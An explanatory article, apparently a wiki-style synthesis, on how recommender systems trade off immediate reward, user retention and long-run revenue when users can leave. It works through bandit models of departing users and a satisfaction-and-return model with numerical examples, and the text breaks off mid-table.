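# Immediate reward, user engagement and revenue in recommender systems whose users can leave

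## Three goals a recommender can pursue

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a particular user sees next from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Social media feeds, video sites, music services and online shops use recommender systems to choose items such as posts, films, songs, products and advertisements. The company running the system has to decide what counts as a good choice. It can try to earn as much as possible from the next item, keep the user coming back, or earn as much as possible over the whole time the user stays. Often the same item serves all three goals, but they conflict when the item that earns the most now also makes the user more likely to leave.

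### How a feed picks the next item

Large feeds work in much the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, compared five social media platforms and found a similar pipeline in each. The system gathers candidate items, scores each one, and then assembles the feed. During assembly, the platform also spaces out posts by the same author and inserts advertising.

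A recommender pursues its goal through the score it uses to rank items, which is usually a weighted sum of predictions. In the code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, released in May (X, 2026), a model estimates the probability that a viewer will like a given post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author, mute, block or report. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for muting, blocking and reporting, then adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

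Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported that on 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it actually uses. JOPR's blog post on that release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The system multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action, not by a count of past actions. So a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply each add 0.05 to a post's score, while a one-in-2,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.117, more than the other two add together. Likes have a low weight partly because they are common, whereas a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect on the ranking.

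All fifteen probabilities in the May release are for what the viewer does on seeing one post, not for whether the viewer will open the app tomorrow or how much the viewer will be worth to advertisers over the next year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies have no good way to measure the long-term effect of showing a single post, whereas they can see immediately whether the user clicked, liked or kept watching. Companies therefore use those actions as stand-ins for the return visits and advertising income they care about. The choice of stand-in matters. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

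### How use becomes money

Most of the money comes from advertising. Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers for each user who sees an ad, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that this affects what a company wants from its feed, since long sessions are worth more to a platform that charges for views and active clicking is worth more to one that charges for actions.

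Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion was advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertising revenue is the number of users times the number of ads each one sees times the average price of an ad. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that daily users rose 3% in a year to 3.60 billion, the number of ads shown rose 14% and the average price rose 12%. The increases in ads and price compound to about 28%, which matches the growth in total revenue. The increases in users and ads imply that each daily user saw roughly a tenth more ads than a year earlier. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but if it also drives people away, the loss appears later, in the number of users.

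With a subscription, the user pays a flat monthly fee whatever the recommender shows, and the company loses income only when the user cancels. Meta earns little this way. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025), Meta's apps earned $50.08 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2025 and $690 million from other sources, mainly paid WhatsApp messaging and the Meta Verified subscription.

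### What "engagement" can mean

*Immediate reward* is what the platform gains from the item it shows now, such as a click or ad income. *Item engagement* is an action on a single item, such as a click, a like, a comment or a minute of watching. *Engagement* on its own means whether and how often a user uses the service over time. *Retention* is closely related and means that users keep returning; companies track it by counting daily or monthly active users. *Long-run revenue* is the total income from a user over time, with later income counting for less. *User utility* is how much the user benefits, by their own considered judgement. It is distinct from how much they use the service, and *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) calls engagement signals "often only a crude proxy" for it.

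Published work does not keep these goals separate, and the word "engagement" causes the most confusion. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues use "engagement" to mean an action on an item and contrast it with retention. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses the same word for the rate at which a user comes back, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues mean by retention. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) includes both, with clicks and purchases as "instant" measures and browsing depth and repeat visits as "delayed" ones. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues treat a user as engaged in any period in which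 the user interacts with the app, and note that a fall in engagement could mean uninstalling the app, going inactive or just closing a session. Readers can therefore learn very little from a finding that "engagement rose" unless they know which of these the researchers measured.

"Maximise" is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company might maximise something. The highest is company-wide goals, such as daily active users and revenue. The second is team goals, which staff check over six to twelve months by comparing users who received new features with a group that did not. The third is the measures used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest is the predictions inside the ranking formula, such as the probability of a click. A company can aim for retention at the highest level while its ranking formula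 uses only predictions of item engagement.

### The captive user

Theorists have mostly studied recommendation as a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. A *policy* is the platform's rule for picking the next item based on what it knows about the user, such as "show sport until the user skips twice, then show economics". Researchers judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much less payoff it gets than the best policy in hindsight.

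In the standard version of the problem, there is always another round. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, observe that the policy in this version affects the rewards but not the length of the interaction, and Calvano and colleagues describe the user in such models as captive. Assuming that users stay keeps the problem simple. If the payoffs also stay the same, the platform can find the option with the highest average payoff and keep choosing it. Once users can leave, each recommendation also affects how many more the platform can make, and randomness in users' behaviour makes that effect hard to see.

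The available data also make it easier to optimise for immediate reward. A click arrives within seconds, but a user departs only once, perhaps weeks later and for many possible reasons. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate the ranking weights that would maximise long-term retention, because experiments have to be large and long, while ordinary usage data mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. Assuming a fixed audience does little harm where the choice of item hardly affects who stays, but elsewhere it ignores the users who leave because of what they were recommended.

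Calculating that cost requires a *discount factor*, written g, which is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of income received one period later. With g = 0.95, a dollar received next period is worth 95 cents today, and a dollar received in fourteen periods is worth a little under 49 cents.

### Three items, three answers

Suppose a platform shows a user one item per period. Each view of an item earns r, and after it the user stays for the next period with probability p. A user who leaves never returns. (Users who can come back call for a longer formula, and platforms that must learn r and p face a harder problem.)

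Let V be what a new user is worth to a platform that always shows the same item. The first view earns r. With probability p the user is still there one period later, in exactly the same position as at the start, and so is worth V again, which counts for gV today. Hence

V = r + gpV, and so V = r/(1 − gp).

Adding up the income view by view gives the geometric series r + gp·r + (gp)²·r + …, which has the same sum. Setting r and g to 1 counts views instead of income, so the expected number of views is 1/(1 − p).

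Now take three items and let g = 0.95.

| Item | Income per view, r | Chance of staying, p | Expected views, 1/(1 − p) | Long-run revenue, r/(1 − gp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.80 | 5 | 6.25 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 10.26 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.98 | 50 | 4.35 |

A platform that maximises immediate reward shows A. One that maximises engagement shows C, which keeps the user for ten times as many views as A. One that maximises long-run revenue shows B.

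If the platform does not know the values in the table and gives its first hundred users A and the next hundred C before settling on B, it loses about 4.0 on each user who saw A and 5.9 on each who saw C, for a total regret of about 990.

The platform cannot do better by mixing the items. If it always shows B, a user who stays until next period has a present value of 0.95 × 10.26, or about 9.74. Showing A once in place of B brings in an extra 0.5 immediately but raises the chance of departure by 0.15, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 9.74, or 1.46. Showing C once gives up 0.7 and saves only 0.03 × 9.74, or 0.29. Both switches lose money, and they would also do so in any later period, because a user who stays is always back in the starting position. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that in their own model, too, some policy that always recommends a single category is optimal when every user has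 the same tastes.

The formula contains g and p only as a product, so a risk of losing the user has the same effect as discounting future rewards more heavily. The effective discount factor, gp, is 0.76 for A, about 0.90 for B and about 0.93 for C. Calvano and colleagues build their analysis on this equivalence and derive an expression of the same form for the value of keeping a user at a constant level of satisfaction.

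### When B beats A, and when the goals agree

B is worth more than A in the long run when r_B/(1 − g·p_B) > r_A/(1 − g·p_A). Both denominators are positive, so this rearranges to

r_B/r_A > (1 − g·p_B)/(1 − g·p_A).

The left side is B's income per view divided by A's, which is 0.67 here. The right side is 0.0975/0.24, or about 0.41. B therefore wins, and would still win if it earned only 0.61 per view.

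The same inequality shows how patient the platform has to be. If A earns more per view and B keeps more users, B wins whenever

g > (r_A − r_B)/(r_A·p_B − r_B·p_A).

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If a company values next period's income at less than 80% of today's, showing A maximizes both immediate reward and long-run revenue.

Even a very patient company may earn more by not maximising engagement, as B and C show. C would overtake B only at a discount factor above 0.7/0.695, which is slightly more than 1, and no discount factor is that high. A company that did not discount at all would still expect 20 from B and 15 from C, because C keeps the user two and a half times as long but earns less than a third as much per view. At g = 0.95, C would have to earn about 0.71 per view to beat B.

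If there are no ties, all three goals agree exactly when the same item has the highest r and the highest p. Immediate reward depends only on r, engagement depends only on p, and revenue, r/(1 − gp), rises with both. If A kept users with probability 0.99, a platform would show it under any of the three goals.

If every item has the same p, long-run revenue ranks the items by r alone. This is a slightly weaker form of the captive-user assumption, in which users may leave, but not because of what the platform shows them. If every item has the same r, long-run revenue ranks the items by p alone and so gives the same ranking as engagement. A flat subscription comes close to this second case, since the fee does not depend on the item. Engagement here means keeping the subscriber rather than increasing hours of use, because a subscriber who opens the app twice a month pays as much as one who opens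 it every day, and costs less to serve.

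## Models in which dissatisfied users leave for good

In the three-item example, all users had the same tastes and the platform knew how likely each item was to drive them away. A platform knows much less about a new user. It has to show the user items to learn what they like, and a bad recommendation may drive the user away before the platform can use what it learned. Several research groups have added this risk to the bandit problem.

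### Departing bandits

Ben-Porat and colleagues call their version *departing bandits*. Users arrive one after another, and each belongs to one of several types, such as people who prefer sport and people who prefer economics. The platform cannot see a user's type. In each round it recommends a category, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on the type and the category. If the user clicks, the platform earns 1 and the user stays for another round. If the user doesn't click, the platform earns nothing and the user leaves for good with some probability, which can also depend on type and category. The number of rounds, called the *horizon*, therefore depends on the platform's policy.

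Take first the case where every user has the same type. Let P be the chance of a click on some category and D the chance of departure after a non-click. If the platform always shows that category, the expected number of clicks V from one user satisfies

V = P(1 + V) + (1 − P)(1 − D)V, and so V = P/(D(1 − P)).

A category with P = 0.5 and D = 1 brings in one click per user on average, while one with P = 0.3 and D = 0.2 brings in 2.14 because users are less likely to leave when they don't click.

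With two user types, the platform also has to work out which type each user is. In this case, Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that a user always leaves after the first non-click. Any user still present has clicked on everything so far, so a policy is a list of categories that the platform recommends in order until the user leaves.

### An example with two types and two categories

Their example has these click rates:

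| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) | Average for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.368 |
| Category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.394 |

Since D = 1, a user who always sees a category with click rate P gives P/(1 − P) clicks on average. A type x user gives 1 click with category 1 and 0.667 with category 2, while a type y user gives 0.389 with category 1 and 0.639 with category 2. Averaged over all users, category 1 gives 0.633 clicks per user and category 2 gives 0.650, so always showing category 2 is the better fixed policy.

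The platform can do slightly better by changing category partway through, because survival is evidence of type. Type x clicks on category 2 a little more often than type y does, so type x users make up a growing share of those who remain. After one click, Bayes' rule gives the probability of type x as

0.4 × 0.40 / (0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.39) = 0.406.

Each further click multiplies the odds of type x by 0.40/0.39, and after six clicks the probability is 0.437.

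Switching permanently to category 1 gains 0.333 clicks if the user is type x and loses 0.250 if the user is type y. This beats staying with category 2 once the probability of type x passes about 0.429, which happens after the fifth click. Waiting one more round is slightly better, so the best policy shows category 2 six times and category 1 from the seventh round on. Even then, category 1 has a lower chance of an immediate click (0.376 against 0.394), but switching is worthwhile because a type x user who clicks will probably click several more times.

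The gain is tiny. Ben-Porat and colleagues report a gain of more than 0.0000122 clicks per user compared with always showing category 2, and their formula gives 0.0000174 for a switch after six rounds. Fewer than four users in a thousand stay that long, and the switch adds less than 0.005 of a click for each of them. Over a million users, it adds about 17 clicks to some 650,000. The example does prove that a platform restricted to fixed categories can lose a little on every user, however much it learns, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

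Planning ahead can matter far more than this. In an example from *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), half the users like category 1 with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.10. The two groups like category 2 with probabilities 0.79 and 0.81, respectively. Users again leave at the first item they dislike. A *myopic* policy, which always picks the category with the best immediate chance of a like, always shows category 2 and averages 4.01 likes per user. Always showing category 1 averages 9.55, the best any policy can do. The paper also proves that in other cases the best policy can beat the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

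The policy that maximises the average number of likes, which Keinan and Ben-Porat call "social welfare", serves half the users very badly. Category 1 makes 47.5% of users leave after the first item, compared with 20% for category 2. Users in the first group give 19 likes each on average, while those in the second give 0.11, compared with 4.26 under the myopic policy.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also work out when switching categories can help the platform. If both types of user prefer the same category, the platform should always show that one. If they prefer different categories, and each category gets more clicks from the type that prefers it, the platform should again show only one, because each click is further evidence that the user prefers the category already being shown. Keinan and Ben-Porat's example is of this kind. Switching can help only when a click on one category is evidence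 that the user prefers the other, and the platform never needs to switch more than once.

### Learning from a stream of users

In the models so far, the platform knows the click rates. If it does not, it must learn them from one user after another. A common method is the *upper confidence bound*. For each option, the algorithm adds a margin to the average payoff so far, then picks the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as an option is tried more often, which gives an advantage to options with little data.

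Ben-Porat and colleagues apply this method to whole policies. The algorithm picks a policy for each arriving user, follows it until the user leaves, and records the user's total clicks as one payoff. There are infinitely many policies, but only those with at most one switch need testing. Late switches hardly matter, because every user has some minimum chance of leaving in each round and very few last long. Ignoring switches after the first H rounds leaves 2H + 2 policies, and the resulting loss shrinks exponentially as H grows. H can therefore grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of users, T. The margins must also be wider than usual, because a few users stay for a very long time and make the totals vary widely.

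The resulting regret is at most of order √T ln T. Leaving the logarithm aside, a hundred times as many users makes this bound ten times as large, so the bound on the loss per user falls to a tenth. The algorithm would still need billions of users to detect the benefit of the switch in the example above, because the difference is only 0.0000174 clicks per user and the standard deviation is about 1. Missing the switch would lose very few clicks, however. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave open how to achieve low regret with more than two categories, or when users of different types sometimes stay after a non-click.

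### Why exploration drives customers away

In departing bandits, the platform can experiment on early users to serve later ones better, but this doesn't help the early users. *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, by Bastani, Harsha and colleagues, instead examines how to learn one new customer's tastes without losing that customer.

Bastani and colleagues begin with data from an airline that emailed seven rounds of discounted destinations to members of its loyalty programme over a year. Everyone got the same offers. The researchers used 130,510 customers' clicks on the first five emails to estimate how relevant each destination was to each customer. They found that the relevance of the sixth email predicted clicks on the seventh, holding the seventh's relevance constant. The coefficient was 0.06 (standard error 0.01), compared with 0.02 for the relevance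 of the seventh email itself. This fits the idea that irrelevant offers lead people to ignore later ones, but the researchers call the result suggestive rather than definitive. The relevance score is based on each customer's past clicks, so it may partly measure a general readiness to click on airline emails.

In one model, the platform knows the characteristics of every product and the distribution of tastes among existing customers, but not a new customer's tastes. Each customer has a tolerance level. If the platform recommends a product whose expected value to the customer is below that level, the customer leaves with probability p. Regret is the value the platform loses by not always showing the customer's favourite product over the T periods a satisfied customer would have stayed. After a customer leaves, the platform loses the favourite's full value in every remaining period.

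No algorithm can keep every customer. Suppose some customers can tolerate only the first of two products and others only the second. The platform cannot tell them apart on arrival, so whichever product it shows first, it risks losing one of the groups. For customers in that group, expected regret grows in proportion to T. Better learning cannot prevent this, because these customers may leave before the platform has any feedback to learn from. Bastani and colleagues therefore judge an algorithm by the fraction of customers for whom regret grows more slowly than T.

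By that measure, standard bandit algorithms can score zero. They keep testing every option occasionally, even those that look poor, in case the early results were misleading. This does little harm when users cannot leave, but when they can, each test of an intolerable product risks losing them. If p is 10%, ten such tests lose 65% of customers and 44 lose 99%. Bastani and colleagues prove that for some sets of products, every customer eventually leaves. The proof uses products so different that a customer's response to one gives no information about the others, so the algorithm can learn about an intolerable product only by showing it.

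A *greedy* algorithm, which always shows whatever currently looks best, can fail in the same way. Because feedback is noisy, a customer may respond badly to a suitable product by chance, and the algorithm then switches to a worse one. Both results are for the worst case. Exploring is much safer when most customers can tolerate most of the products.

As a remedy, Bastani and colleagues propose narrowing the choice of products before the customer arrives. For each product, the platform estimates the probability that a random new customer would tolerate it. It then picks the set with the highest total probability in which no two products differ by more than a chosen amount. An ordinary bandit algorithm explores only within that set. A wider set is more likely to include the customer's favourite, but also more likely to include something intolerable, so the set should be narrower when customers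 are less tolerant. At the extreme, it contains only the product that is most often a favourite, and at least the customers who like that product best will stay.

This approach works by giving up on customers with unusual tastes, whose favourites are probably not in the set. Bastani and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that such customers are rare and that looking for products to suit them puts the majority at risk. The choice may be good for business, but people with niche interests would get a service designed for others. Revising the set as feedback comes in does not reliably solve the problem. In Bastani and colleagues' simulations, frequent revision made customers leave sooner because the changes were based on noise in their responses.

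Simulations based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, tested the method on more realistic tastes. They compared a greedy algorithm, Thompson sampling, and Thompson sampling on a restricted set of films. Thompson sampling is a bandit method that draws a plausible guess at the customer's tastes and shows the best film under that guess. Each simulated user could stay for up to 100 periods. When an intolerable film drove users away 1% of the time, restricting the set made little difference. At 10%, users shown films from the restricted set stayed 1.8 times as long as under the other algorithms, rising to 2.14 times at 50% and 2.32 times at 100%.

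The test simulated whether viewers left or stayed. To estimate tolerance, Bastani and colleagues assumed that MovieLens users with fewer than 27 ratings had given up because they disliked the recommendations. Those users gave only slightly lower ratings, averaging 3.56 out of 5 compared with 3.67 for everyone else, and people stop rating films for many other reasons. The simulations are good evidence that restriction helps if users behave as the model assumes, but much weaker evidence that real users behave this way.

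### Fatigue and second chances

Leaving is less drastic in other models. In *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020) model a user who scrolls through a list and may leave after any item, but is more likely to leave after one they did not click. Users also tire of repetition, so an item's appeal is its basic relevance multiplied by a factor that falls with the number of similar items already shown.

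If the platform knows these quantities, it can easily find the best order by ranking the items within each topic by relevance, discounting every item after the first for repetition, and then sorting all the items by their discounted scores. Suppose two sport articles have relevance 0.50 and 0.48, an economics article has 0.46, and repetition lowers the score of a second article on the same topic by about 10%. The second sport article drops to 0.43, so the economics article goes between the two sport articles.

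The chances of leaving do not affect this order. An appealing item near the top makes the user more likely both to click and to keep scrolling, so the two goals do not conflict. The exit rates affect only how fast the platform learns. Having to learn how quickly users tire increases regret more. In simulations with 10,000 users and otherwise identical settings, regret was about 278 clicks when the platform knew the effect of repetition and about 1,238 when it did not.

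Cao and colleagues also estimated exit rates from eight days of advertising records for 1.14 million users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, treating a long period of inactivity as leaving. Users carried on 84.3% of the time after a click and 82.3% after a non-click. At those rates, someone who clicked on every ad would see about 6.4 before leaving, and someone who clicked on none would see about 5.6. The continuation rates in the two-type version of departing bandits are very different, at 100% after a click and zero after a non-click. Ignoring a single ad seems to make users only slightly more likely to end a shopping session, although these data don't show whether many ignored ads make people give up the site.

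*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models users who can come back after leaving. Leaving ends only the current visit, and the platform keeps what it has learned for the next one. The chance of leaving depends on whether the user liked the current item and the one before it, so a disappointing item is more likely to make the user leave if the previous item also disappointed.

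The platform can use this to choose when to experiment. Suppose users leave only after two disliked items in a row, and that they like the best type of item 90% of the time and another type 80% of the time. Showing the second type once, straight after a liked item, reduces the number of likes over the rest of the visit by 1 on average. Showing it straight after a disliked item reduces it by 10, because the user will leave if they dislike this item too. Yang and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's score after a liked item, which favours options it has tried less often, and subtracts the margin after a disliked item, which favours options already known to be good. If users leave in a pattern that makes mistakes do more harm after a liked item, the rule has to be reversed.

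Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, so each doubling of visits adds about the same amount of regret. This is much slower than the √T growth for departing bandits, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the logarithmic bound grows without limit as the two best options become harder to tell apart, while the √T bound holds however close they are. A more informative comparison is with the model of Bastani and colleagues, in which a failed experiment can lose the platform everything it would ever have earned from the customer, rather than at most the rest of one visit, as here.

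### When creators can leave too

On many platforms, content creators can leave too. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that already knows everyone's tastes. In each period, the platform assigns every user a fixed number of creators. Users leave for good if any of those creators is too far from their interests, and creators leave for good if their audience is too small.

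In a small example, four users each see one creator per period, and each creator needs at least two viewers to stay. Users 1 and 2 will accept only creator A. User 3 prefers A but would accept B, and user 4 will accept only B. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, A gets three viewers and B gets one. B then leaves, and user 4 leaves in the next period because no acceptable creator remains. If the platform shows B to user 3 instead, each creator gets two viewers and everyone stays, though user 3 gets a slightly worse match.

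When users see several creators, such losses can spread. If a user leaves, every other creator they were watching loses a viewer, which may push one of those creators below the minimum and drive out more users. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite research on the streaming site Twitch, which found that when a star left, both viewing and production fell in the categories closest to that star's. They prove that, in the worst case, giving users their favourites keeps a vanishingly small share of the total engagement that a forward-looking policy would keep.

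Finding that better policy is hard even with perfect information. If only creators can leave, a fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible total by adding creators one at a time. If users can leave too, guaranteeing any fixed fraction is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest a practical alternative, which is starting with the creators who have the smallest potential audience and assigning them as many suitable users as possible. In their simulations, this tends to keep more engagement than user-centred matching in cases where user-centred matching does badly.

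The item most likely to keep one user today may therefore not be the best for keeping users in general. The single-user models cannot show this because their content never runs out.

### What the single-user models leave out

Most of the single-user models assume that leaving is final. In departing bandits and in the main model of Bastani and colleagues, the user never returns, and Cao and colleagues follow each user only until the first exit. Yang and colleagues allow returns, but a bad visit does not affect whether or when the user comes back. None of the main models therefore covers a user who stays away for a month because of a bad week and then returns, or lets the platform's choices affect how long the user stays away.

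In an extension, Bastani and colleagues let customers return after an absence and find that their impossibility result no longer holds if each absence lasts at most about the square root of T, or about 100 periods for a customer who would otherwise stay for 10,000. Losing some customers was then no longer inevitable, though restricting the choice of products still helped in their simulations.

The second assumption is that reward rises and falls with user satisfaction. In the departing bandits model, a click gives the platform a reward and guarantees that the user stays for another round. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that the model would be the same if clicks counted as the user's benefit instead of the platform's. Bastani and colleagues measure the platform's success by the customer's utility. In the other two models, a click or a like never makes the user more likely to leave.

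Immediate and long-run reward can still conflict under this assumption, as the examples with hidden types show, and a category with many clicks can also lose many of the users who do not click. But the assumption rules out any single event that both rewards the platform and makes the user more likely to leave. Examples of such events are an advertisement that earns money but annoys the viewer, and a misleading headline that gets the click but makes the reader less likely to come back.

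## A model in which users can return and revenue conflicts with satisfaction

Calvano and colleagues drop both of these assumptions. In their model, users can come back after an absence, and an item that earns the platform money can also make users less satisfied.

### Satisfaction, demand and friction

Each item has a revenue, r, and an experience value, e, which is positive if the item makes the user happier with the service and negative if not. An item can have any combination of the two. An advertisement that fills the screen might earn 3 and have an experience value of −1, while a friend's holiday photos might earn 0.5 and have an experience value of 1.

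The user's *satisfaction state*, x, is the sum of the experience values of everything the platform has shown them so far. It starts at zero, so a user who has seen that ad twice and the photos once has x = −1.

Satisfaction determines how likely the user is to visit in the next period. A current user stays for the next period with probability f(x), where f is the *demand function*, which never falls as x rises. An absent user returns next period with probability (1 − c)f(x), where c is the *friction*, between 0 and 1. With f(x) = 0.8 and c = 0.25, a current user stays with probability 0.8, and an absent one returns with probability 0.6 in each period. An app that can send notifications may have less friction than a website that cannot.

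While a user is away, the platform earns nothing from them and shows them no content, and x keeps its value from the end of the last visit. The platform therefore cannot win back an unhappy user with better content.

The platform maximises long-run revenue, discounted by g for each period, including periods when the user is away. Calvano and colleagues use discounting partly because the usual alternative, average revenue per period, may not exist. For example, a policy could show items earning 1 for a while, then items earning −1 for three times as long, then items earning 1 for longer still, and so on. The running average would keep rising and falling without settling on a value.

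A policy does not need to depend on the user's full history, because two current users with the same x and the same demand function will respond in the same way from now on. If a best policy exists, some rule of the form "at this level of satisfaction, show this item" is equally good. A best policy always exists when the platform has a finite number of items.

### Absence as extra discounting

In the three-item example, the risk of permanently losing a user had the same effect as heavier discounting. Calvano and colleagues' central result extends this to users who may return.

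To see why, take a user who has just finished a visit with satisfaction x, and write f for f(x). Let D be today's value of one unit of income that the platform will receive at the user's next visit, whenever that is. Let B be the same quantity for a user who is away in the current period. One period later, the absent user has either returned or is still away and in the same position as before. Hence

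B = g[(1 − c)f + (1 − (1 − c)f)B], and so B = g(1 − c)f/(1 − g + g(1 − c)f).

The current user either visits again next period, with probability f, or is away:

D = g[f + (1 − f)B].

Substituting for B gives D = gF(x), where F is the *modified demand function*:

F(x) = f + (1 − f) · g(1 − c)f/(1 − g + g(1 − c)f) = (1 − gc)f/(1 − g + g(1 − c)f).

Calvano and colleagues give the longer form, which simplifies to the one on the right. (One line of their proof has cf as the chance of return where the model requires (1 − c)f, but the formula they reach is correct.)

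Now number the user's visits instead of the periods. Let rₙ be the revenue from visit n and xₙ the satisfaction just before it. Long-run revenue is the expected value of

r₁ + gF(x₂)r₂ + gF(x₂)·gF(x₃)r₃ + …

The discounts multiply because the length of each absence depends only on the user's satisfaction when it began. Absences also don't affect what the platform shows next, since x does not change while the user is away. Demand therefore affects when the platform gets paid, and the items the platform chooses determine how much it gets paid.

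We can check F at the two extreme values of c. If c = 1, nobody returns and F(x) = f(x), so the effective discount factor is gf(x), which matches gp in the three-item example. If c = 0, being away makes no difference to the chance of a visit, and F(x) = f/(1 − g + gf). A user who brings in r per visit at constant satisfaction is then worth r/(1 − gF) = r + gfr/(1 − g). As expected, this is the value of one visit now plus a probability f of a visit in every later period.

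With g = 0.95 and f = 0.6, a user who brings in 1 per visit is worth 2.33 if leaving is final, 9.37 if c = 0.5 and 12.40 if c = 0. Free return can also change which item is best. In the three-item example, item A would be worth 24.30 and item B 19.05 with free return, compared with 6.25 for A and 10.26 for B if nobody came back.

Economists already had tools for problems of this kind. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) lists models of asset prices, savings and monetary policy in which the discount rate varies with circumstances, and extends the standard theory to cover them. According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), the usual results hold if the discount factor always stays below some fixed number less than 1. That condition holds here because F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the discount factor gF(x) never exceeds g.

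### Trading revenue for satisfaction at a fixed rate

The discounting result holds for any collection of items. To find the best policy, Calvano and colleagues use a simpler case, which they call the linear setting. Items lie on a line from i = −K to i = K. Item i earns C_R + i and changes satisfaction by C_E − i, where C_R and C_E are nonnegative constants and C_E is less than K. The two values always add up to C_R + C_E, so an item that earns one more unit of revenue adds one less unit of satisfaction. The item i = C_E leaves satisfaction unchanged. This setting describes a shop's pricing well, since each pound added to a price moves a pound from the customer to the shop.

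Demand in this setting is a step function. The probability of a visit stays constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, as if users fell into a few types, such as daily, weekly and rare visitors. Many small steps can approximate a smooth curve.

Under the best policy, satisfaction only ever moves in one direction. Suppose the platform moves a user from x to y in one visit. It earns C_R + C_E + x − y now, and the user is then worth gF(y)V(y), where V(y) is the most the platform can earn from a user who visits with satisfaction y. The total is

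C_R + C_E + x + [gF(y)V(y) − y].

The part in square brackets depends only on the destination. The platform therefore ranks any destinations that two users can both reach in the same order, even if the users' satisfaction differs. If the best policy moved a user up from x to y and then down to z, the platform would have preferred y to z on the first visit and z to y on the second. These preferences contradict each other, because the platform could have moved the user from x to z on the first visit and kept the user at y on the second. The same argument rules out a fall followed by a rise. If destinations tie, the platform can always choose the lower one.

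Satisfaction also cannot settle between thresholds. If it did, the platform could show one item that brings in slightly more revenue, let satisfaction fall a little without reaching the next threshold down, and hold it there. The platform would earn more, and the user would visit just as often. Satisfaction cannot rise forever either, because above the highest threshold, raising it further reduces revenue without bringing more visits. Satisfaction therefore either stops at a threshold or falls without end while the platform shows its highest-revenue item every time.

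Because future revenue is discounted, a platform should take revenue early and invest in satisfaction late, as long as satisfaction stays between the same two thresholds. Taking one more unit of revenue today and giving it back in satisfaction at a later visit loses no visits and brings the money in sooner. To lower satisfaction to a target, the platform shows the highest-revenue item until it is within one step of the target, then takes a smaller step to reach it. When it is raising satisfaction, it takes the smaller step first. Calvano and colleagues prove that if reaching a target takes at least n visits, the best policy that ends there reaches it within n + k + 1 visits, where k is the number of thresholds.

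### Finding the best policy

These facts reduce the many possible policies to a short list. From any threshold, the platform can hold satisfaction where it is, let it fall indefinitely, or move to another threshold and do the best it can from there. Dynamic programming solves such problems by working backwards, first computing the values of the final positions and then using those values to compute the values of the positions that lead to them.

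The algorithm makes two passes. The first searches only policies under which satisfaction never rises, working up from the lowest threshold to the user's starting point at zero. The second searches policies under which satisfaction never falls, working down from the highest threshold to zero. Since the best policy moves satisfaction in only one direction, the better of the two results at zero is the best overall. Each pass compares each threshold with every other at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to k² if the number of visits needed to get from one threshold to another is treated as a constant.

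For example, let g = 0.9, c = 0.5, K = 2, C_R = 2 and C_E = 0. The platform's items can then earn from 0 to 4. An item that earns 2 leaves satisfaction unchanged, one that earns 4 lowers it by 2, and one that earns 0 raises it by 2. Demand has thresholds at −1, 2 and 5.

| Satisfaction | Chance of staying, f | Modified demand, F | Effective discount, gF | Value of holding, 2/(1 − gF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
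| Below −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| −1 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.786 | 0.707 | 6.83 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.7 | 0.928 | 0.835 | 12.12 |
| 5 and above | 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.882 | 16.97 |

The two passes go as follows.

| Pass | Satisfaction | Options and their values | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
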